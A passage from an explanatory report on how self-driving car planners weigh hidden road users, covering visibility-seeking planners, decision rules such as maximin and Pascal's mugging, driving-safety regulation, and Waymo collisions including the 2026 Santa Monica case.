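The longer view is enough for the car to pull out and look. Suppose it moves into the oncoming lane at 12 m/s, watches for 1 s and needs 2 s to move back. In those 3 s it travels 36 m and an oncoming vehicle at 20 m/s travels 60 m, so it needs 96 m of clear road. Completing the overtake might take 9 s at an average of 17 m/s, which requires 333 m by the same calculation. A planner that requires a view of all 333 m before pulling out may never overtake. If the planner accounts for being able to decide later, it can pull out with a view of 110 m and continue only if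 the car then sees that the road is clear.

Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller, in *Generating Efficient Behaviour with Predictive Visibility Risk for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2020), made a planner seek out such views by adding a visibility term to its cost. The software scatters 50,000 imaginary vehicles over the lanes that matter for the next manoeuvre, with random positions and speeds. It ignores those in places the car can see. The visibility risk is

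R = (1/N) Σ PᵢSᵢ

where N is the total number of imaginary vehicles. Pᵢ is 1 if vehicle i would hit the car and 0 otherwise, and Sᵢ is the square of their relative speed divided by the square of the highest possible relative speed, 30 m/s. If 2,000 of the 50,000 would hit the car at a relative speed of 15 m/s, R is 0.01. The planner predicts R over about the next second for each path and acceleration it is considering. A path that will soon reveal more of the road gets a lower cost.

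The planner still rejects any action that would enter the reachable set of visible or hidden traffic. The visibility term only affects its choice among the remaining actions, so a bad prediction of what will be visible wastes time but does not remove the safety check.

In one simulation, the car followed a vehicle travelling at 6 m/s on a curved two-way street. It moved to the left edge of its lane, saw that the oncoming lane was clear for long enough and overtook. The car abandoned the manoeuvre in a second simulation, where an oncoming vehicle was too close, and in a third, where a second slow vehicle came into view ahead of the first. Without the visibility term, the car never started to overtake, because moving off the centre line was penalised and brought no benefit, and the reachable set of hidden traffic always filled the oncoming lane.

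The term also helped in a simulation of a real junction in Karlsruhe, where a parked car blocked the view to the right. The car moved left and began braking earlier, so it braked more gently and kept a higher average speed than with the planner from Orzechowski and colleagues. Wang and colleagues assumed perfect detection of visible traffic and tuned the cost weights by hand. They tested their planner only in simulation, as did Zhang and Fisac and Nyberg and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues used small robots, but none of the four planners was tested on a real road.

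A robot may also gain a better view as a side effect of staying farther from blind corners. The planner from Firoozi and colleagues has no visibility term, but it turns wide around these corners, which lets the robot see around them sooner.

On a street with parked vehicles on both sides, moving away from one blind area brings the car closer to another. Gilhuly, Sadeghi and Smith (2024) point out in *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions* that planners that score each blind area separately can get stuck between these conflicting demands. Their software instead gives each position in the lane a single score for everything the car would see from there. It considers only hidden places from which someone could reach the car's path in time.

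For each of those places, it draws a line from the possible viewing position and multiplies the probabilities that the cells along the line are free. If the line crosses two cells with occupancy probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the chance of a clear view is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The average of these chances over all the hidden places is the expected share of them that the car would see. The software then rescales the scores so that only differences between positions affect the plan.

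In one example, a parked car hides the area where people wait at a crossing. From the middle of the lane, the ego vehicle sees this area so late that it has to slow down even if nobody is waiting. If it moves left early, it can keep its speed when the area is empty. However, the method calculates every view as if other objects stayed still, so it works better for parked cars than for moving trucks.

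### When a better view is worth the delay

A better view is useful only if it could change what the car does. Let c be the time it takes to get the view, q the probability that the view will allow a faster manoeuvre, and S the time that manoeuvre would save. If safety is the same either way, looking is worthwhile when

qS > c

In the truck example, dropping back 10 m at 12 m/s delays the car by about 0.8 s. If the car has 2 km left on the road and could drive at 20 m/s after overtaking, it would save about 65 s, so dropping back is worthwhile if the chance of a clear road is above about 1.3%. With only 300 m left, overtaking would save less than 9 s, and the chance would have to be nearly 10%. If the car is about to turn off, dropping back for a better view has no benefit.

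None of these planners makes this calculation directly. Wang and colleagues give a better view a fixed weight in the cost function, whether or not it is likely to lead to a faster manoeuvre. Gilhuly and colleagues score how much hidden space the car would see, so a large area that hardly affects the route can outweigh a small gap that does. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a planner for robots in unmapped three-dimensional spaces, notes that the regions offering the most information may not be the ones blocking the robot's progress. Its planner therefore chooses views that can confirm whether the space needed for the next movement is safe.

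A planner can also account for what it will observe later, valuing each observation only for the better decisions it allows. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) does this for games in which each player sees only part of the situation. In several versions of a pursuit-evasion game, players who actively gathered information did better than those who did not. The researchers did not try to make the method fast, but a car has only a fraction of a second to compute each plan.

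Moving sideways can also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. A car at the left edge of its lane has less room if an oncoming vehicle drifts towards it, and other drivers may think it is about to turn or overtake. Zheng and colleagues argue that expert drivers usually keep to their path at blind junctions and adjust their speed instead, and their planner does the same. They accept that changing path to see more could improve safety in less orderly places, such as those with many pedestrians.

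## Which unseen threats a planner should admit

Before a car can plan for a blind area, its designers must decide what might come out of it. In the crest test by Nyberg and colleagues, the planner did not have to allow for oncoming cars. If it also had to allow for a driver speeding towards the ego vehicle in the same lane, no fallback would pass the check, because that driver could hit the ego vehicle even after it had stopped. The guarantee therefore depends on the designers' decision to leave that driver out.

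A planner can search for the worst case only among the threats its designers have admitted, so every worst-case guarantee on a public road depends on a similar choice, such as the top speed Koschi and Althoff assume for hidden vehicles.

### Three actions at the crest

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches the crest at 15 m/s. It can hold that speed, slow to 11.3 m/s so that it can stop within the 15 m of road visible from the top, or stop short of the top and wait in case anything comes over, for a total delay of 30 s. Beyond the crest there may be nothing, a stationary car, or a wrong-way driver who approaches at 30 m/s and does not brake.

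The table gives the penalty for each combination in seconds of delay. A collision counts as a million seconds, as in the earlier crest calculation.

| Action | Empty road | Stationary car | Car speeding the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Slow | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1,000,000 |
| Wait | 30 | 30 | 1,000,000 |

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed comparing actions by their worst outcomes and choosing the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, because it maximises the minimum utility. If c(a, s) is the cost of action a in hidden state s, the rule looks for

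min over a of [ max over s of c(a, s) ]

When the table includes only the empty road and the stationary car, the worst outcomes are 1,000,000 s for holding speed, 1.1 s for slowing and 30 s for waiting, so a car using maximin slows. Adding the wrong-way driver makes the worst outcome 1,000,000 s for all three actions, so maximin cannot rank them. It cannot even rule out waiting, although slowing is never worse and saves 29 s in two of the three columns.

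Small changes to the penalties break the tie in odd ways. If the planner added the delay to the collision penalty, it would hold speed, because that leads to the same crash with no delay beforehand. If harm instead grew with the square of the impact speed, the planner would wait. With the braking and reaction time used earlier, the two cars would collide at a combined speed of about 44 m/s if the ego vehicle held its speed, 40 m/s if it slowed and 30 m/s if it waited. On the scale used before, those crashes would score about 18.7, 15.6 and 8.6 million seconds. A maximin planner would then stop before every blind crest because of a driver it will almost never meet.

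### Other ways to choose

Expected utility is the expected-cost rule already applied to the crest. If P(s) is the probability of hidden state s, the planner looks for

min over a of Σ P(s) c(a, s)

If all collisions carry the same penalty, the wrong-way driver adds almost exactly the same amount to every action and does not affect the choice. The break-even probability for the stationary car therefore stays at 1.1 in a million. If the true figure is 0.5 in a million, holding speed has an average penalty of 0.5 s and slowing has a penalty of 1.1 s, so the car holds its speed.

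Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimising the largest regret. An action's regret in a given state is its cost minus the lowest cost of any action in that state. All three actions have zero regret against the wrong-way driver, since nothing the car does would help. The largest regret is nearly 1,000,000 s for holding speed, 1.1 s for slowing and 30 s for waiting, so the car slows, however unlikely the stationary car is.

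The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a rule for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single value. It is called maxmin expected utility. For each action, the planner finds the probability distribution in a set 𝒫 that gives the highest expected cost, then picks the action for which that cost is lowest:

min over a of [ max over P in 𝒫 of Σ P(s) c(a, s) ]

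Suppose the developer's best estimate of the stationary car's probability is 0.5 in a million, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 5 in a million. At the top of that range, the expected loss from holding speed is 5 s, so the car slows. If more data narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 0.8 in a million, the car would hold its speed. The rule is the same as expected utility when the set contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible distribution.

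The next table uses the wider range and gives the wrong-way driver a probability of up to 0.1 in a million. Expected utility is calculated with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 in a million.

| Rule | Without the wrong-way driver | With the wrong-way driver, all collisions equal | With the wrong-way driver, harm depends on impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Hold speed | Hold speed | Hold speed |
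| Maximin | Slow | No ranking | Wait |
| Minimax regret | Slow | Slow | Wait |
| Maxmin expected utility | Slow | Slow | Slow |

The case for expected utility is strongest when the probabilities are accurate, because a fleet that maximizes it will then have the highest total utility over many crests. But measuring a rate of 0.5 in a million to within about 20% would require observing around 200 million crests.

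Maximin needs no probabilities, and it makes sense against an opponent who can pick the worst moment, like the pursuer in Zhang and Fisac's game. A broken-down car is not an opponent, so using maximin to plan for one means accepting any amount of delay on all the other days to improve the worst one.

Minimax regret ignores harm that no action could prevent, which is useful here, but adding an option the car never takes can change which action it chooses. Suppose action A causes no delay on a clear road and 10 s of delay if there is a queue beyond the crest, while action B causes 6 s and 5 s. Their largest regrets are 5 s and 6 s, so the car chooses A. Adding action C, which causes 20 s of delay on a clear road and none if there is a queue, raises A's largest regret to 10 s. B's stays at 6 s and C's is 20 s, so the car switches to B.

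Maxmin expected utility makes a planner more cautious when data are missing, and it can become less cautious as data arrive. Someone still has to set the range of probabilities it considers. At the crest, only the upper end of that range matters, and raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 in a million is enough to change what the car does.

### Pascal's mugging

Expected utility works poorly for hypothetical threats that are extremely unlikely and extremely harmful. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), about a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky had named two years earlier.

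A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger sum the next day. The wallet holds 10 livres. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 100 livres back, and a much smaller chance of getting 20,000, because he doubts the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep the promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸). The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

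The problem arises even though the offer is finite, because the mugger can increase the promise faster than Pascal lowers the probability he assigns to it. While the offers were in money, that probability fell quickly enough to protect him.

A planner has the same problem if its designers keep adding hypotheses. Suppose one of them imagines a tanker beyond the crest that would explode on impact and kill a thousand people. The designer assigns this a cost of a trillion seconds and a probability of one in 100 billion. The tanker then adds 10 s to the expected cost of holding speed, twenty times as much as a stationary car with a probability of 0.5 in a million. The car slows at every crest because of a probability that nobody could measure. Maximin is even more vulnerable, since it would respond to the tanker at any probability above zero.

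One remedy is to cap utility. If Pascal valued no reward at more than 10 quadrillion days, the expected gain could never exceed the one day he gives up. Similarly, capping the penalty for any crash at a billion seconds would cut the tanker's contribution from 10 s to 0.01 s. But the planner would then treat every crash that reached the cap as equally bad. If the penalty for one death was a billion seconds, the planner would have no reason to prefer a crash that killed one person to one that killed a thousand.

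Another remedy is to ignore any hypothesis below a certain probability, such as one in 100 million. This removes the tanker, but the result depends on how the software divides up the possibilities. A stationary car with a total probability of 5 in a million is well above the cut-off. If the software lists it separately at each of 1,000 equally likely positions, each entry has a probability of 5 in a billion, and the planner ignores them all. Repetition is also a problem, because a fleet that passes 100 million crests a year would meet a one-in-100-million hazard about once a year.

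Priors can also penalise extreme claims directly. The economist Robin Hanson proposed what an encyclopedia article, *Pascal's mugging*, calls a leverage penalty. He argued that if one person's choice decides the fate of n others, only about one person in n can be in that position, so the probability should shrink in proportion to n. A larger n then no longer raises the expected reward. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might also apply to hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously. For example, an automated lorry at a level crossing could derail a train carrying several hundred people. If the developer estimated that risk from accident records and then divided it by the number of passengers, the lorry would drive far too dangerously.

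*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. For a planner, averaging over possible mistakes can raise the expected cost. If the tanker's estimated probability is equally likely to be a thousand times too high or too low, the average is about 500 times the original estimate, and the expected cost rises from 10 s to about 5,000 s. Allowing for mistakes helps only if there is reason to think such estimates are usually too high.

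A planner may have reason to ignore an unseen threat when people have imagined disasters on only one side of a decision. If a car slows for a tanker it cannot see, another unseen tanker could be following and run into it. Without evidence about either tanker, the planner has little reason to count only one. This argument is weaker when the evidence favours one side, and the threat need not be fantastic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic probabilities that everyday actions could affect it.

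For a car, accident records are a better defence than any of these formulas because they show how often both large and small crashes happen. But they don't cover the rarest events, so for those the developer still has to choose a limit, a cut-off or a penalty.

### The limited-visibility rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, makes this choice explicit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) starts from the worst case, in which every hidden position might contain a vehicle moving at any speed. It finds that a car planning for this case could never pull out of a side road with a limited view, because however far the car can see, a vehicle just out of sight might be fast enough to make the merge dangerous.

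Under the rule, the car must therefore plan for a hidden road user at any position and speed unless that would be an "unreasonable situation". One kind of unreasonable situation is a hidden road user moving at a speed outside the lower and upper limits set by the developer. These limits cover movement both along the road and sideways, and depend on the location and who has priority. In the earlier side-road example, raising the upper limit from 15 to 20 m/s would mean the car needs to see about 45 m along the main road instead of about 34 m.

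At the crest, a minimum speed of zero keeps the stationary car but excludes the wrong-way driver, whose speed along the lane is negative. A minimum above zero would exclude the stationary car as well. The same definition can therefore give very different protection, depending on the minimum chosen.

The other kind covers situations that could arise only if someone had already broken the rules. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s². It needs 45 m to stop, so it would have to stay that far back to be safe from a stationary car hidden by the one in front. The paper argues that motorway drivers commonly keep a much shorter distance. The following car may instead assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead.

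If the driver in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the following car may be unable to avoid it. The paper acknowledges that no one may be clearly responsible for such a crash, because the following driver made a permitted assumption and the driver who swerved was not in the collision. The paper also proves that no collisions occur if everyone follows the rules, but that proof cannot cover a crash that begins with someone breaking them.

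The car may similarly assume that pedestrians hidden behind parked cars will not run out in front of it. It then doesn't have to crawl below 1 m/s, as Mobileye calculated it would if it allowed for the fastest possible pedestrian. But this assumption excludes the child who runs into the road, the case that motivated much of the work on occlusion. Since the limits can vary by location, the developer could raise the assumed limit on pedestrians' sideways speed near a school.

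RSS distinguishes assertive driving, which it permits, from aggressive driving, which it forbids. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the RSS rules into formal logic, calls this distinction fundamentally social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Engineers can calculate which crashes a car would avoid by limiting its speed in case of hidden pedestrians, but a street's residents and a carmaker may reasonably disagree about how high that limit should be.

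The industry standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a safety model must include, such as limits on speed and braking. It doesn't set numerical values for them, so two developers can both follow the standard and still pass the same parked van at different speeds.

### Legal tests

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divides situations by how likely they are. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations that a vehicle can handle in normal operation. Critical scenarios include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, in which the vehicle has to act promptly to reduce harm. The wrong-way driver would probably be a critical scenario. The car would not have to stop at every crest in case one appeared, but it would have to brake or steer when one did.

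European Commission guidance on exemptions for automated vehicles uses a different test, under which a vehicle must not cause accidents that are foreseeable and preventable. Wrong-way driving does happen, so it is foreseeable. But the ego vehicle cannot prevent a collision with a wrong-way driver at the crest, so the test excludes this threat for the same reason that it has no effect on minimax regret. The hidden child is harder to exclude, because a driver can foresee a child behind a van and can prevent the collision by slowing to walking pace. The test therefore also needs some standard for how much slowing is reasonable.

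In car parks, the law requires planners to allow for almost every unseen threat. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits automated valet parking to 30 km/h and requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that are in its path, cross it or cut in. The tests include objects behind a curve, objects within a metre of the top of a downward ramp, and moving objects hidden from view. Such strict rules are practical where cars can drive slowly without holding up other traffic. But the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to, so the tests would not cover a child smaller than that.

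The *Statement of safety principles* section of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law already applies this benchmark to human drivers, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

The government published draft principles in June 2026. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues that a careful and competent driver is safer than an average one, because the average includes distracted or drunk drivers. It also says it is unrealistic to expect zero collisions. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one. Developers argued that nobody had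 defined a higher standard or could measure one, and one respondent warned that overly cautious vehicles might provoke humans to drive aggressively.

The government's call for evidence also produced no clear definition of the benchmark. Most respondents described behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, and the draft principles are built around these. The standard is easy to apply in simple cases, since a careful driver slows beside an ice-cream van and does not stop at every crest. But a developer cannot use it to decide whether to assume a pedestrian speed of 1.6 or 2.8 m/s on a particular street. The government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA (2026)).

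The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 use almost the same benchmark. They consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Countries have to write the technical regulation into their own law before it binds anyone. UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, but will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026).

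Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft technical regulation as requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". When a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to reduce its severity. The draft contains no numerical performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

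Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the competent-driver benchmark. They could use a reference-driver model, a list of behaviours or both, and the guidance would not presume that any approach is better. Regulators could then question the manufacturers' explanations, but manufacturers would still be the first to decide which hidden road users to plan for.

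### Who bears the risk

Holding speed over the crest saves the ego vehicle's passengers 1.1 s. If a broken-down car is on the other side, its occupants are in the crash too but gain none of that time. The division is more unequal beside a parked van, where a collision can kill a child on foot and leave everyone in the car unhurt. An expected-cost calculation adds these harms and benefits together, so it can favour holding speed without showing who bears the risk.

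Legal tests based on total risk have the same limitation. The 2022 European regulation defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the overall risk to occupants and other road users, compared with manual driving. Suppose manual driving on some network injures 100 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated driving would injure 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall from 120 to 70, but pedestrian injuries would rise by half. A regulator could detect that increase by checking each group separately.

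One argument for letting a planner ignore some unseen threats is that people who ride in cars also walk, so over a lifetime everyone gains from faster journeys and bears some of the risk. This is least convincing for young children, who cannot choose a quieter street or judge a car's speed. Rules that let a car assume a hidden pedestrian will stay put give pedestrians more of the responsibility for avoiding a collision, and young children are the least able to take it on.

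The choice of which threats to admit matters more for a fleet than for a single driver. A driver who forgets that a child may run out from behind a parked van is a danger mainly on the streets where that person drives, but a developer who leaves this threat out of the planner leaves it out of every car in the fleet. The developer can also correct the mistake in every car with one update. The draft UN regulation would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, report safety-relevant events and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. This can bring an excluded threat back into the planner, but sometimes only after a collision has exposed someone to it. Part of the judgement about how cautious a planner should be also comes after the event in the United States, where federal investigators have examined whether a robotaxi was cautious enough.

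## The costs of too little and too much caution on the road

Waymo's robotaxis have hit several road users who were hidden behind other vehicles until moments before the crash. Nyberg and colleagues summarise three of these collisions, which Waymo reported to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in October 2023, February 2024 and April 2024.

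The October report, republished as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6405*, describes a robotaxi crash in San Francisco a month earlier. The robotaxi stopped at a stop sign, then set off again while a city bus was still crossing the junction. The bus hid a car entering from the side, and the car and the robotaxi collided in the middle. Nobody reported an injury.

In February 2024, also in San Francisco, a robotaxi was passing behind a delivery truck at a four-way stop when a cyclist following the truck turned left across the robotaxi's path. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7075*, the cyclist had entered the junction without stopping. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the cyclist, who had minor injuries.

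The April report, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7421*, concerns a crash in Phoenix in March. A robotaxi was passing a queue in the next lane at 25 mph when an oncoming car turned left through a gap in the queue. The robotaxi hit the car's side, and a passenger in the car reported a minor injury.

In San Francisco, the bus and the truck were already moving out of the way, so the robotaxis might have had a clear view after a short wait. A 12 m bus travelling at 5 m/s passes a given point in 2.4 s. In Phoenix, the queue was stationary, so the robotaxi would have had to pass it more slowly. These are Waymo's own accounts, and NHTSA made no finding of fault. Nyberg and colleagues point out that the human road users did not avoid the collisions either.

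### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV.

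NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked. The difference between a parked car and a queued one could matter to a planner that looks for hidden pedestrians only behind parked vehicles, because a child can get out of either just as easily during school drop-off.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the robotaxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. It braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

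### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo calls this model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". It represents a sober, alert driver who is watching the road when the danger appears. The model estimates when such a driver would notice something unexpected and how long they would take to respond. The response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. The model then simulates an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking, based on how people have responded in real conflicts.

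Waymo's post doesn't give the response time it used for this crash, but the speeds allow a rough estimate. At a constant braking rate, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance travelled. The square of the robotaxi's speed fell by 253 (17² − 6²), and that of the simulated driver's speed fell by 93 (17² − 14²). If both braked equally hard, the simulated driver braked for 37% of the robotaxi's braking distance. At 7 m/s², the robotaxi would have braked for about 3.6 m, and the simulated driver would have started braking about 0.3 s later.

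A delay of that size is plausible, so the 14 mph figure is not obviously unfair to human drivers. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed, but the post does not include the simulation, so outsiders cannot check how Waymo applied the model here.

The comparison also seems to start both drivers at the same speed, so it tests how well the robotaxi reacted once the girl appeared, but not whether it should have been driving more slowly beforehand.

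### Was the approach cautious enough?

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the robotaxi had "exercised appropriate caution" on its approach. The agency noted that the robotaxi was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It planned to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits.

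The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the robotaxi had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, according to the NTSB. It may not have been speeding in that zone, since accelerating gently from 15 mph, at about 0.75 m/s², would have brought it to 17 mph by the time it had to brake. But the risk of a child running out continued beyond the 15 mph zone.

Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story from 9 November, mentions the NHTSA investigation without reporting an outcome.

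Waymo's December 2025 software recall mainly concerned a different problem. Its robotaxis had been passing school buses that were displaying flashing red lights. Waymo had finished installing the fix in November, but most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after that. A fleet operator can update every car at once, but the update may not fix the problem.

The school bus rule also shows that a law can remove the need to estimate a hidden risk. A driver who sees the flashing lights must stop whether or not a child is about to step out from in front of the bus. No such rule applied to the queue in Santa Monica, so Waymo's software had to choose a speed.

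### How much slower would have been enough?

Suppose the robotaxi had started braking at the same place and at the same constant rate, but from a lower speed. It could have stopped before reaching the girl if its starting speed was no higher than

√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

This is only 1.1 mph below its actual speed. Since Waymo gives the impact speed as "under 6 mph", the true figure under these assumptions would be slightly higher. At 15 mph, the robotaxi would have needed 89% of the available braking distance and, braking at 7 m/s², would have stopped about 40 cm short of the point of impact.

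The calculation leaves out the distance the robotaxi travelled while its software and brakes were responding. A slower car would have covered less ground in that time, leaving it slightly more room to brake. Brakes also take a moment to reach full force, so the braking rate was not constant.

A larger uncertainty is where the robotaxi would have been when the girl ran out. The calculation puts it in the same place whatever its speed, but a car driving more slowly along the street would have been further back, and she might have crossed safely in front of it. It could also have been alongside the queue just as another child ran out.

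The point of impact suggests that timing mattered. The girl came from the robotaxi's left and hit its front near the right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. If the robotaxi had braked from 16 mph at 7 m/s², it would have reached the same point about 0.2 s later. At a running speed of 3 m/s, she would have been 0.6 m further on and might have been out of the way, even if the robotaxi had not stopped in time.

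The 15.9 mph figure is also specific to this encounter. If the girl had emerged when the robotaxi was 1 m closer, it could have stopped in time only from 13.5 mph or less, and from 17 mph it would have hit her at about 10 mph. To protect a child who might run out at any moment, it would have had to go even slower. The formula used earlier for parked vehicles gives the robotaxi a top speed of about 9 mph, assuming that the child runs at 3 m/s and that the robotaxi passes 1.5 m from the queue, takes 0.2 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s².

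On a 200 m street, driving at 15 mph instead of 17 mph adds about 3.5 s, while driving at 9 mph adds about 23 s. The robotaxi in Santa Monica had no passengers to delay, but it could have held up traffic behind it.

### How human drivers compare

A human driver can compensate for a slower reaction by approaching more slowly. The table extends Waymo's comparison to other speeds. It assumes that the vehicle is always in the same place when the girl emerges, that both drivers brake equally hard, and that the human starts braking later by the same interval as before.

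| Speed before braking | Robotaxi's impact speed | Attentive human's impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An attentive human approaching at 13 mph would have hit the girl at about the same speed as the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's faster reaction therefore made up for its approaching about 4 mph faster. Whether it drove more safely than a careful human depends on whether that person would have slowed to 13 mph beside the queue.

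Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers. He added that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. In the table, a human driving at the 25 mph limit barely starts to brake before the impact.

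Human drivers slow for places where someone might be hidden, and Engström and colleagues designed their active-inference model to capture this behavior. But a driver who passes a queue at 15 mph is relying on children not to run out. The driver may also be using clues, such as a car door opening or a parent looking across the road.

For a direct comparison, researchers could record how fast human drivers pass the same queue at the same time of day, and whether they slow when children are nearby. They would also have to decide whether to use average or careful drivers as the benchmark.

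### Being hit from behind

A car that slows when the road looks clear may surprise the driver behind. If that driver matches the slowdown after a delay of t seconds, the gap between the cars shrinks by

Δv × t

where Δv is the reduction in speed. With a delay of 1.5 s, slowing from 17 to 15 mph shortens the gap by 1.3 m, while an emergency stop from 17 mph shortens it by 11.4 m. Slowing slightly before a blind spot therefore adds little risk of being hit from behind, and it may prevent an emergency stop that would add much more.

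The most useful recent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymos drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even very minor contact, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They compared these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways.

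| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate divided by human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
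| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven vehicles. With only 13 crashes, the data are also consistent with no difference, but there is no sign that Waymo's braking causes an unusual number of rear-end collisions.

Being hit from behind still accounted for 20% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers, because Waymos had so few crashes of other kinds. Counting crashes without considering miles driven can therefore make a car look prone to being hit from behind even when it is hit less often per mile than human-driven cars.

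Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these, moving in 13, giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle in six, and stopped for a passenger in four. In the remaining crash, a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic. Unnecessary braking is most likely to be a factor in the 13 crashes where the Waymo was moving, although a car that waits too long at a stop sign can also surprise the driver behind.

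The comparison may also vary by city. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's own study, covers 56.7 million miles. According to ScienceBlog, it found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles much less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos slightly more often in Phoenix.

None of these comparisons matches Waymos with human drivers on the same streets. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human rates also include drunk and distracted drivers. A robotaxi could brake unnecessarily quite often and still compare well with those rates.

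### Blocked streets and uncomfortable rides

Most unnecessary braking does not cause a crash, so its other harms rarely appear in crash reports. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Cruise's robotaxis braked too hard or stopped in traffic, and Cruise later recalled its software.

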